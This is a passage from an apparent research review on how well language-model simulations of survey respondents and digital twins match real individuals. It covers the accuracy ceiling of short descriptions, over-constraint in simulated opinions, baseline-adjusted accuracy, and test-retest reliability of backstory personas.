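Asking the model repeatedly does not restore the missing variation either. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 people, the variance across its repeated answers was only 12 percent of the variance among real people that the description does not explain.

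### The ceiling of 0.44

A short description limits how well anyone can predict an individual. Let m be the conditional mean and e the part of a person's answer that the description does not predict:

answer = m + e

Because e is uncorrelated with m, the covariance between m and the answer is just the variance of m. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation(m, answer) = SD(m) / SD(answer) = √0.192 ≈ 0.44

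So even a perfect account of the type would correlate at only about 0.44 with the individuals in it. A better statistical model might find patterns the regression missed, but probably not many. When the researchers tried a more flexible method, a version that ignored interactions between the facts had 92 percent of the explanatory power of one that included them.

The simulations reached 64 and 59 percent of this ceiling, and their agreement with individuals came almost entirely from the type. If a simulated answer carried no information about a person beyond the conditional mean, its correlation with that person's real answer would be the product of two correlations, one between the simulated answer and the conditional mean and the other between the conditional mean and the real answer. Averaged across questions, this product is about 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The observed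 correlations were 0.28 and 0.26. The small excess could come from patterns in the 31 facts that the regression missed.

The models' answers also matched the type imperfectly, correlating with the conditional mean at less than 0.6. This qualifies the claim that simulated answers estimate a group's average well. In units of human variance, the mean squared distance from the conditional mean was 0.808 for real people, 0.829 for Gemini and 0.773 for GPT-5-mini. Removing each model's average error on each question reduced the distance to 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini.

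With that correction, one simulated answer predicts the group's average better than one real member's answer does. But averaging the answers of two real people who fit the description would reduce the human distance to about 0.40, which is lower than either model's. The correction also requires human data.

### Fewer independent opinions

The simulated answers to different questions were also more closely related. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which is calculated from the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of correlations between the 15 questions:

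participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio would be 15 if the answers to all 15 questions were unrelated, and 1 if they all moved together. It was 9.67 for real people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated opinions therefore vary along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real ones. This is called over-constraint, meaning that simulated answers to different questions are more strongly correlated than real people's answers.

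The models answered each question in a separate prompt, so their earlier answers could not influence later ones. Noise in human answers explains some of the difference, because it weakens correlations and raises the ratio. If every human answer had a reliability of 0.7, removing the noise would lower the human figure from 9.67 to about 7, still clearly above 5.

The Lithuanian data show over-constraint too. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked whether the answers distinguished between scales meant to measure different things, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. By a common statistical criterion, a third of the pairs of scales were too similar to count as distinct among the real employees, compared with an average of 67 percent in the simulations. They suggest, but have not tested, that a model may read one general trait, such as "hardworking", into a description and apply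 it to every question that seems related.

### The cue closest in meaning

Suchecki and Florès also used Shapley values to examine which facts the models relied on. A fact's Shapley value measures how much it improves the prediction on average when the facts are added in many different orders. If one of the 21 value portraits was close in meaning to the question, that portrait usually dominated the simulated answers. The table gives two examples, with each fact's share of the variance that the whole description explains.

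| Question | Closest value | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility to reduce climate change | Caring for nature | 24.9% | 53.5% | 62.4% |
| Government should reduce income differences | Equal treatment and opportunities | 14.1% | 47.6% | 67.0% |

For real people, the best predictor of both answers was the country they live in. Country has no obvious link to climate responsibility, but it reflects a great deal about the society around a person. Across all 15 questions, country accounted for 32.3 percent of what the description explains about real people's answers, compared with 13.8 percent for Gemini's and 8.9 percent for GPT-5-mini's. The models relied on no fewer facts overall, but they gave too much weight to facts that sound relevant and too little to country.

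One item from the Lithuanian questionnaire, on which people rate their agreement with "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5, shows what this means for individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė simulated 30 of the employees 20 times each with 31 models. The descriptions covered demographics, employment, and ratings of how intense recent changes at work had been and how relevant they were to the person.

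The models treated the relevance rating as if it measured dislike of change. If an employee had called the changes irrelevant, the models usually gave answers for that employee that showed a dislike of change. The average correlation between the relevance rating and the simulated dislike of change was −0.72, whereas among all 263 real employees it was −0.14. The correlation between the simulated answers and the same people's real answers was only 0.05.

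Two women in the panel had given identical ratings, 7 out of 10 for intensity and 9 for relevance. One, a 46-year-old manager, answered 1. The other, a 29-year-old non-manager, answered 4, the strongest dislike of change among the 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 2 for both in all 20 runs. A third woman, who had rated the relevance of the changes at 2, answered 3. Gemini 3 Flash answered 5 for her in 12 runs and 4 in the other eight.

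GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs, so its average of 1.99 was close to the human average of 2.07, even though it hardly distinguished between people. This example was chosen as an illustration and covers only one item and a small panel, but the pattern appeared in nearly every model.

To test whether the models depend on such cues, Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential facts for each question from 1,000 of their descriptions. The variance in GPT-5-mini's answers explained by the description fell from 0.427 to 0.230. The remaining 28 facts had explained only 0.184 when the model was given the full description, so their influence grew. In an earlier run that removed only the most influential fact, the second most influential usually took its place.

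The share of answers that fell on the most popular option rose from 45 to 55 percent, and the answers did not become more varied or tentative. A reader could not tell from the answers that the model lacked the most relevant information. The same could happen when a life story includes nothing about the subject of a question.

### How much a short description contains

A short description may contain little about a person's opinions, which would explain part of the models' failure to capture the individual. In a follow-up with the same questionnaire, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested this by forecasting each person's answers in two ways. One forecast gave everyone the answer frequencies of 163 other employees, and the other used a regression on the facts in the person's description. The regression's forecast error was only 1.0 percent lower.

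The study also covered 14 decision models, a new kind of language model that returns a probability for every point on a scale. All of them predicted individual answers worse than the simple frequencies did. A regression trained on 163 people may miss some useful patterns, and the European descriptions, which included value portraits and country, were more informative. But if a description contains almost nothing about a person's attitude, even an ideal model can only give the typical answer.

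Both Lithuanian studies also scored how closely whole simulated samples matched the real one. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the spread of answers, the correlations between items and several other properties. In the follow-up, the best of 47 text-generating models scored 0.813. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents with realistic answer frequencies and correlations, scored 0.824 without the descriptions or a language model, so a high score does not require information about individuals.

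Newer models in the follow-up, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, have not solved the problem. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score reliably higher in any of the ten. But the score is too coarse to rank the best models against real people. In one comparison, eight models scored higher than the average for a second sample of 100 real employees.

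### The reply from supporters of life stories

Some features of the European study may have exaggerated its results. The value portraits always came immediately before the question, which may have increased their influence. The prompts were in English for all 28 countries and called each person a "consumer", although many questions concerned politics. Both models were instruction-tuned, whereas the Berkeley group recommends base models for this work. Suchecki and Florès themselves cite evidence from the Pew panel that base models better preserve differences between demographic groups.

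Supporters of backstories have a more basic objection, which is that these studies used lists of attributes, and a life story is supposed to supply what such a list omits. The ceiling of 0.44 applies only to those 31 facts. If accounts of childhood, work and family contain further information about a person's attitudes, they raise the ceiling, and a model that can use the information could match the individual more closely.

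Putting the descriptions into prose did not make the models more similar to the human sample. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 32 models a paragraph version in their first study, similarity fell by an average of 0.03. The paragraph also left out the two ratings of workplace change, so the drop may not be due to the wording. It didn't add any of the life events that the supporters consider important.

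Suchecki and Florès doubt that more detail will necessarily help. Each added fact gives the model another cue, so the answers may become more predictable from the text without becoming more like the person's. They acknowledge that the form of the information may matter as well as the amount, since Park and colleagues predicted people's answers better from two-hour interviews than from demographics, and with less distortion. Unlike an invented story, those interviews came from the people whose answers the model had to predict.

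## Does personal detail tell the model anything about the individual?

The two views of a model's answers, that it answers as one particular person or for a type of person, lead to different predictions about the effect of adding more than demographics to a prompt, and digital twins make it possible to test them. If the model answers for a type of person, a long record of someone's life or opinions should add little to what their age, education and party already suggest. If such a record makes the model answer as one particular person, it should bring the answers closer to that person's and help distinguish them from others with the same demographics.

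Two teams have tested this on a large scale, and their results seem to conflict. Researchers at Columbia University found that giving a model hundreds of a person's earlier answers barely improved its accuracy. Park and colleagues at Stanford used two-hour interviews instead and found a substantial improvement.

### Twins built from hundreds of answers

The Columbia twins come from a public dataset called Twin-2K-500, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Database Report*. In early 2025, 2,058 US adults completed four waves of questions, which took almost two and a half hours in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions. Of these, 279 came from personality tests, including scales for environmental values and for individualism and collectivism, and 85 tested reasoning and knowledge. The rest covered demographics, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases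 in judgment, and whether people would buy certain products at a given price.

Toubia and colleagues set aside the 88 questions on biases and purchases, put the other 412 answers in the prompt, and had GPT-4.1-mini predict the 88. The fourth wave repeated those 88 questions to measure people's own consistency. For a question with two options, a prediction scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. For a numerical answer, the score depends on the size of the error:

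accuracy = 1 − |simulated answer − real answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a simulated 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

The twins' average accuracy was 71.72 percent, and people matched their own earlier answers 81.72 percent of the time. Toubia and colleagues report the ratio of the two, about 88 percent, as normalized accuracy. Random guessing scored 59.17 percent, which is 72 percent of the human figure, so the twins covered a little over half of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency. The test did not compare the twins with demographic personas, so it could not show whether the other answers in the prompt helped.

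### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, added that comparison in a much larger study. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. Some studies reused published experiments and others used new material. Each person's twin answered the same questions, with a prompt that included the person's complete earlier record of about 128,000 characters. The main results use GPT-4.1.

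| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Personal information in the prompt barely improved accuracy. Adding the demographic facts raised it by 0.012, and adding the rest of the record raised it by another 0.002, an increase that could easily be due to chance. With no personal information, the model's improvement over random answers was 88 percent as large as with the full record.

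An accuracy near 0.75 is also easy to reach. If people's answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, random answers would score 0.667 and always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75. Absolute scores therefore mean little without a baseline. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built twins of 88 crowd workers whose answers were off by an average of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale, which they describe as a high degree of accuracy. The Columbia formula converts this error to an accuracy of 0.80, but to judge that figure we would need the score of a model with no information about the workers.

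Personal detail made more difference to the correlation. The full record raised it by about a third compared with demographics, and it was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The record therefore contains some information about individuals that the model can use, and this counts against the view that a twin answers purely for a demographic type. The amount is small, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 percent of the variance in people's answers. Noise in those answers is not the main reason. If their reliability were 0.6, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.197 to only about 0.25. (The model without personal information has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.)

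The results are less encouraging for values than for other subjects. Correlations were higher for outcomes about cognitive skills, technology and personality than for political outcomes and questions where one answer is more socially acceptable.

Peng and colleagues tried to improve the twins in several ways, including using GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. The best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning at a temperature of 0. These models are now about a year old or more, but the newer ones did no better than GPT-4.1, which suggests that a stronger model alone might not have helped much.

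### Closer to the generic model than to the person

Peng and colleagues also measured the average distance between answers as a share of each scale. The answers of a twin with the full record were 0.252 from its human's, 0.175 from those of the model with no personal information, and 0.132 from those of a twin with only the demographics. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did. The researchers compare the answer the model gives without personal information to a prior belief, which the personal record should update. They think the record moves the answers in the right direction but not far enough.

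This comparison puts the twins at a disadvantage, because a person's answers contain more noise than the generic model's. When participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the 88 repeated questions a second time, their answers differed from their first by an average of 0.18 of the scale, about the same as the distance between the twins and the generic model. Those questions were different from the ones compared here, and some had only two options, where any change counted as the maximum distance. Only a retest on the new questions would show how much of the 0.252 comes from the twin's errors.

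### How normalized accuracy flatters a simulation

Park and colleagues report much better results for individuals, but their headline figures need a baseline too. Their main test uses 150 items from the General Social Survey and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the person's exactly. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each item was correct 59.3 percent of the time. Dividing this by people's retest agreement of 79.5 percent gives the normalized accuracy:

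59.3 / 79.5 = 0.746, or about 75 percent

A method that treats all 1,052 participants as identical would therefore seem to be three quarters as good as the participants themselves. A more informative scale gives a score of 0 to the most common answer and 1 to people's own retest:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

For simulations with the interview in the prompt, this is (69.4 − 59.3) / 20.2, or 0.50. The table applies both calculations to the published accuracies, and its results differ from the published normalized figures by up to 0.01.

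| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Normalized | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

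The normalized figures for demographics and for the richest prompt are both high, at 0.76 and 0.92, but the rescaled figures are 0.05 and 0.67. Rescaling makes demographic personas look far worse and makes the contribution of personal detail much clearer.

The baseline has one advantage over the model, because it uses the sample's own data to find the most common answer. When Park and colleagues instead took the most common answers from the public 2022 General Social Survey, those answers were correct 56.3 percent of the time on the 132 items that could be compared.

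The low score for self-descriptions is relevant to fictional backstories. Each participant wrote a short paragraph about their background, personality and demographics, as they might describe themselves to a stranger. The model had to predict the same person's answers, yet the paragraph was barely more useful than ignoring who the person was. The demographic prompt stated the person's ideology and party, which a self-description might leave out. A true account can evidently reveal very little about someone's survey answers if it is short and covers other subjects.

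Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weight model on other participants' answers to the same items. This training reached 75.2 percent (0.79 on the rescaled measure) with interviews and survey answers as input, but 62.2 percent (0.14) with demographics alone. Learning how other people answered the questions was therefore of limited use without a detailed record of the person.

### Better ranking without better accuracy

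In the Columbia results, the full record improved correlation but not accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate how much they lack control on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4.

| | First person | Second person | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 2 | 4 | n/a |
| Twin with demographics | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Twin with the full record | 3 | 5 | 1 |

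Both kinds of twin are one point off for each person, so both have an accuracy of 0.833. The demographic twins give the same answer for both people and cannot rank them, which the researchers count as a correlation of 0. The twins with the full record place both people too high but rank them correctly, which gives a correlation of 1. In the mega-study's real results for this question, the full record similarly raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

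A little algebra shows when a better ranking also reduces the error. Suppose that human answers have a standard deviation of 1 and that the simulated answers have the right average, a standard deviation of s, and a correlation of r with the human ones. Then:

mean squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs

Giving everyone the average answer has an error of 1, so the simulation is better only if s is less than 2r. At the mega-study's correlation of 0.197, the spread of the simulated answers would have to be less than about 39 percent of the human spread. This threshold is only a guide, because the mega-study uses absolute errors rather than squared ones. But it explains how a model can extract real information from a personal record and still lose the benefit by reacting too strongly to it. The models in Suchecki and Florès's study reacted too strongly to short descriptions.

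How serious this is depends on what the digital twin is for. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) treats every digital twin as a lossy representation that needs only to be realistic enough to be useful. A company that wants to know which customers are most worried about privacy can use a good ranking even if all the predicted scores are wrong. The claim that a model has a real person's values requires more, because a simulated answer of 5 misrepresents the view of someone who answered 4.

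### Why the two teams' results differ

One difference is how the teams calculate correlations. Peng and colleagues compare people on one question at a time. Most of the Stanford team's correlations compare one person's real and simulated answers across several questions. These correlations can be high even if the simulation gives everyone the same answers. Suppose one person answers three questions with 7, 4 and 2, another answers 6, 5 and 1, and the model gives 6, 4 and 2 for both. The correlation across questions is 0.99 for the first person and 0.94 for the second.

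A similar pattern appeared with the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and neuroticism. In Park and colleagues' study, demographic simulations had an average correlation of 0.73 with people's scores across the five traits. Their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if the model had given everyone the sample's average scores. Personal detail from the interview and survey answers improved both measures here, raising the correlation to 0.86 and lowering the error to 0.47.

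The teams also disagree about accuracy, which the choice of correlation cannot explain. The choice of language model doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Park and colleagues first ran their study with GPT-4o, which is older than the Columbia team's GPT-4.1, and with a more elaborate prompt. GPT-4o was less accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 at every level of detail, but adding the interview and survey answers raised its accuracy by 12.1 percentage points over demographics, close to the 12.4-point gain for Claude Opus 5.5.

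The Columbia baseline also includes more demographic detail. It has 14 facts, including religion, religious attendance, income and marital status, while the Stanford baseline has only age, gender, race, ideology and party. Some of what counts as personal detail in the Stanford study is therefore already in the Columbia baseline. Scoring may widen the gap further, because only the Columbia formula gives partial credit for near misses.

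The most important difference is probably in the questions asked. The General Social Survey has been running since 1972, and a model's training text may contain a lot about how Americans' answers to it are related. Many of the mega-study's questions were new. In one of its experiments, the twins did not show people's usual tendency to stay with a default option, but they did in a classic version of the same experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the published result.

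The Stanford prompts also contained more information relevant to the questions. The interviewer asked directly about political views, voting, race, religion and policing. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey items that nearly duplicated an interview question, then had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and judge what they revealed about the remaining 150. Claude found the answer stated for 10.5 percent of a person's items, and either stated or implied for 41.4 percent. The survey prompts had a similar advantage because they contained the person's answers to other items in the same survey. For example, a model predicting someone's opinion of premarital sex could have that person's opinion of sex between young teenagers in its prompt.

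In the Stanford team's economic games, by contrast, extra personal detail did not improve the model's predictions. Participants divided real money with others, and no transcript stated how they would play. The model found grounds for inferring a choice in only 5.5 percent of cases. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When the questions lay outside what the record covered, the Stanford data showed the same lack of improvement as the Columbia data.

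### The Columbia tests on Stanford data

Park and colleagues also repeated the mega-study's tests of whether simulations resemble individuals, using the General Social Survey answers of 200 participants. Demographic simulations matched the generic model's answers 75 percent of the time and the person's own answers 61 percent of the time, so they were closer to the model than to the person, as in the Columbia results. Simulations given the person's interview and survey answers matched the generic model 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent of the time. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 80 percent of the time.

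A related test compared each simulation's answers with the individual's own answers and with those of a demographic simulation of that individual. Simulations from self-descriptions were closer to the demographic answers by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations given the interview and survey answers were closer to the individual's own answers, but only by 3.6 points (95 percent interval 1.1 to 6.1), so they still matched the demographic answers almost as well.

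These results refute the strongest form of the type view, in which extra detail about a person only makes the model's stereotype more elaborate. They are still consistent with the mega-study, because the questions were again familiar ones and the record contained a lot of information relevant to them.

### Relevance matters more than length

Other researchers have reproduced both results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, examined whether twins' answers have the same measurement properties as people's. On the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, six newer or different models were 67.8 to 72.0 percent accurate, much like GPT-4.1-mini. Most of their individual-level correlations were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce, but the correlations across one person's answers were medium to large. The twins'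 answers were also too high for people at the low end of a scale and too low for people at the high end.

Zhang and Ma then had models predict answers to a Big Five test from different parts of the record. The full record gave the best results, but a selection of answers closely related to the traits did nearly as well, and occasionally better. Demographics alone did clearly worse. Adjusting the twins' average answer to each question removed most of the error in the averages but had little effect on the individual-level correlations, so this correction does not help tell people apart. For more than half of the test's items, the strength of the relationship between item and trait differed between the twins and the real people, and it was often stronger among the twins.

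Personal detail has also improved predictions of individual differences outside the United States. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used a survey of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain to compare prompts containing seven demographic facts with prompts containing about 175 of a person's answers. They used Qwen 3 14B, a model small enough to run locally, to protect the data. The table gives the individual-level correlations for three questions. The last column is for a random forest, a conventional statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same question.

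| Question | Demographics | About 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

These improvements are larger than the mega-study's, and they appear in correlations across people, the measure that the Columbia team prefers. Garzón and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Stanford study, removed only the target question and left closely related ones in the prompt, so the relevance of the details could also explain their results. The random forest's higher correlations suggest that the records contained information the language model didn't use, although the random forest had the advantage of learning from other people's answers.

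Length seems to matter much less. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 percent of the interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, still well above the 60.4 percent reached with demographics. A bullet-point summary of the interview reached 68.7 percent, so most of the useful information was in what people said, not how they said it. The mega-study's twins performed about as well with a 13,000-character summary as with the full 128,000 characters.

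The interviews used in the Stanford simulations lasted two hours and included many questions about society and politics, but the transcripts stated or implied the answers to only 26 percent of the items on political attitudes and voting and 24 percent of those on social and moral attitudes. They stated the answers outright for only 2 percent and 1 percent, respectively. An invented story of a few hundred words about childhood and work will usually contain less. It may still convey some information indirectly, because simulations based on interviews were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those based on demographics even on items whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. But the story would neither state nor imply the answers to most moral and political questions, so the model would have to get them from somewhere else.

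### A test that both teams could share

Any researcher could settle part of the disagreement without new interviews, because the mega-study's questions, human answers and code are public. They could give Claude Opus 5.5 or another current model the same questions and personal records. If accuracy with the full record rose well above accuracy with demographics alone, the older models were the problem. If it did not, the likely cause would be the questions or the records.

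Separating those two causes would require both kinds of record from the same people. Researchers could interview the Twin-2K-500 participants with the Stanford protocol, then ask them new, unpublished questions about values on two occasions. Some questions should be close to what the interview covered and others far from it. The Columbia team would have to take part, because privacy rules prevent it from sharing the identifiers others would need to contact the participants. Ideally, an outside group would do the scoring, because three of the Stanford researchers founded a company that develops simulations of people and the team has not released its interviews publicly.

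Studies should report scores for the most common answer and the participants' own retest, along with correlations across people. The most direct test of whether the model learns about the individual would be to give it the record of a different participant with the same demographics. Accuracy should barely change if the model learns only what type of person the participant is, but it should fall if the record contains information specific to its author. The size of the fall would measure how much the model had learned about that individual beyond their type.

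## Does the simulated person give the same answers in the next wave?

People's values are usually stable, so someone who says this week that tradition matters a great deal to them will probably say so again next week. If a life story gives the model one coherent character, that character's answers should be just as stable. Researchers can compare them with the answers of real people in survey panels, which interview the same people in repeated waves.

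### Noise, stable differences and changes of mind

Someone who answers 4 in one wave and 5 in the next may have changed their mind, or may hold the same view and have picked a neighboring option by chance. Researchers need at least three waves to tell these explanations apart. If chance is the only cause, answers correlate equally well between any two waves, for example at 0.70. If people's views also drift, and correlate at 0.9 from one wave to the next, the correlation between answers falls to 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 for consecutive waves and to 0.70 × 0.9² ≈ 0.57 between the first and third.

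A simulated person with an unchanged prompt cannot change their mind. When the same model receives the same story and question again, any difference between the two answers is noise. Researchers can therefore calculate reliability directly, using the scatter of each simulated person's repeated answers as the variance within people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

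Suppose four simulated people have average answers of 2, 3, 5 and 6, so the variance between them is 2.5. If each person's answers vary around their own average with a variance of 2.5, reliability is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2.5) = 0.50. If that variance is only 0.5, reliability is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5) = 0.83. Real people whose answers correlate at 0.70 across two waves would fall between these two groups.

For a measure to be reliable, each person's answers must stay similar between waves and also differ from other people's. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked about dislike of change, GPT-5.4 mini gave almost the same answer for everyone. Reliability is low in this case because the answer, though easy to predict, can hardly be used to tell which person the model is simulating.

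### A human panel asked twice in ten days

Bang and colleagues have made the most direct comparison between backstories and a human panel. In their main sample, 622 US crowd workers answered 14 questions about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. The researchers simulated these people with two open-weight, instruction-tuned models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and drew each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options.

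They compared a plain demographic persona with three kinds of backstory:

- An Argyle-style backstory presents the respondent's attributes in the first person.
- A generated life story is a text of about 120 words that the model writes to fit the respondent's demographics, without mentioning political issues.
- An Anthology story is one of 400 that the model wrote without knowing anything about the respondents, and that the researchers then matched to them by demographics.

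The researchers also calibrated every method in the same way. For each question and party, they shifted the simulated answers until their distribution matched that of a separate human sample. For each method, they also chose how random the answers should be, using the level with the best combined score for reliability and correlations. The low reliability of the backstories below therefore results from both the text and the chosen level of randomness.

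The table gives the results for Qwen. Reliability is relative to the human panel, so 1 means that the simulated people are as consistent as real ones. The correlation error measures how far the correlations between questions are from the human ones, and comparing two separate human samples gives an error of 1.10. The last two columns show the results when the researchers forced each persona to answer consistently.

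| Persona | Reliability | Correlation error | Reliability, forced | Correlation error, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.52 | 1.65 | 0.94 | 2.54 |
| Argyle-style backstory | 0.33 | 1.51 | 0.95 | 2.51 |
| Generated life story | 0.43 | 1.46 | 0.99 | 2.29 |
| Anthology | 0.59 | 1.87 | n/a | n/a |

Bang and colleagues also counted how often two answers to the same question fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, as when someone favors a policy in one wave and opposes it in the next. Real people crossed the midpoint in 8.1 percent of cases. Simulated people on Qwen crossed it in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases under the methods the researchers compared with their own.

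Someone who ran a simulated panel before and after a political event could easily mistake these changes in answers for persuasion. On a typical question, about 150 to 180 of every 1,000 simulated people would switch sides even if nothing had happened, compared with 81 of every 1,000 real people, some of whom had really changed their minds. The overall percentages for and against might hardly move, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

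### How noise hides over-constraint

Across three models and three US surveys in the same study, simulated people with only a demographic persona gave answers on unrelated subjects that were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Adding a backstory often brought the correlations closer to the human level, but Bang and colleagues argue that much of this improvement comes from noise rather than from the life story making simulated people more individual.

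Random scatter weakens every correlation. If answers to two questions have the same reliability, then:

observed correlation = correlation between stable views × reliability

Suppose real people's answers to two questions correlate at 0.30, and the simulated people's stable views correlate at 0.50. If the simulated answers have a reliability of 0.60, their observed correlation is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, the same as for real people. The simulated people's stable views are still too strongly correlated, but the researcher would find this out only by asking them the questions again.

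Bang and colleagues tested for this by sharpening the answers, which means raising each option's probability to a power and rescaling. They used the 20th power to force consistency, so a persona with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three options would almost always choose the first. Personas with generated life stories then gave answers about as reliable as people's, but their correlation error rose from 1.46 to 2.29. Correlations between answers on unrelated subjects rose from 1.02 to 1.65 times as strong as people's. Without random variation in their answers, the personas in each party mostly gave their party's typical answers.

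Anthology is a partial exception. On Qwen, its unsharpened answers were already just 0.66 times as correlated across subjects as people's were, and no degree of sharpening brought its calibrated answers to even 80 percent of human reliability. This is partly because the calibration adds randomness of its own. If the model gives the same answer for many stories, matching the human distribution means moving some of those simulated people to other options, and nothing in the model's output determines which ones.

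Without calibration, Anthology did reach human-level reliability, with a correlation error of 2.32 on Qwen. The other methods compared had errors of 2.88 to 3.39 at that level of reliability. Stories written independently of the respondents thus seem to produce some lasting differences between simulated people that a demographic profile does not. This modestly supports the Berkeley group's view, although the correlations were still far from human ones.

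The differences also depended on the subject. In a third survey, which asked about federal spending in five areas, Anthology with Gemma and calibrated answers reached only 0.22 of human reliability. A method that drew each answer at random from the distribution for the respondent's party, without a language model, reached 0.21. On these questions, the stories added almost no consistency between waves.

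The Berkeley researchers could object that this was not a fair test of their method. They recommend base models, but no base versions of the models in this study were available. When Bang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models Anthology's original prompt, "Tell me about yourself", the models described themselves as AI, so the researchers asked them to write in the voice of a randomly chosen American adult instead. The stories were about 150 words long, whereas those in *Deep Binding* average about 2,500 tokens. Longer stories from a base model might do better, but nobody has yet reported testing them against a panel that answered twice.

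### Lasting deviations from the party line

Bang and colleagues' own method tries to make simulated people differ from one another without making them inconsistent. For each person, the researchers randomly draw three traits, add them to the demographic profile, and keep them fixed: how closely the person follows politics, how important six basic values are to them, and how their views on each subject differ from those of people with similar politics. In one example, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics is somewhat more conservative on climate than people with similar politics, and noticeably more liberal on bank regulation.

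The method gives more of these deviations to people who follow politics less, based on political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 theory that only politically engaged citizens have opinions that form a consistent ideology. In the human panel, the correlation between waves was 0.75 for independents and 0.65 for strong partisans, so weak ties to a party evidently did not make people's opinions less stable. The method therefore treats unusual opinions as lasting.

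With moderate sharpening, this method reached 0.95 of human reliability on Qwen, with a correlation error of 1.68. The simulated people crossed the midpoint in 7.4 percent of cases, close to the 8.1 percent for real people. At 90 percent of human reliability, the method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of model and survey, but its lead on the federal spending survey could have been due to chance with both models.

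To check whether any extra detail would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the political traits with hobbies and daily routines. On Qwen, the correlation error was 2.46 for a demographic persona with the same sharpening, 2.10 with hobbies and routines, and 1.68 with the political traits. Hobbies and routines therefore produced a little under half of the improvement that the political traits did. On Gemma they produced about a quarter. Detail with no obvious bearing on politics can apparently give simulated people somewhat different opinions that persist, but there is no reason to think that a real person with those hobbies would hold those opinions.

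The deviations also did not spread to subjects that the prompt did not mention. When the prompt stated deviations only for climate, financial regulation and infrastructure, answers about veterans' care and taxes were still 1.53 times as strongly correlated with the rest as real people's were, practically the same as with a demographic persona. A life story usually leaves out most political subjects, so this result counts against the idea that a few distinctive details will lead the model to form an individual view on everything else.

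This method's success does not support the person claim either, because the researchers drew the traits at random and never fitted them to any individual's answers. A simulated population can therefore have realistic reliability and fairly realistic correlations even if none of its members corresponds to a real person.

### Simulations that change too little

Gemma usually had the opposite problem to Qwen. It tends to give one option nearly all of the probability, so most of its simulated people were about as reliable as real people, or more so. On Gemma, every method except Anthology produced fewer midpoint crossings than the human panel. Bang and colleagues' method produced crossings in only 0.4 percent of cases, because they kept the degree of sharpening that suited Qwen. They acknowledge that modeling real changes of opinion is beyond the scope of their work.

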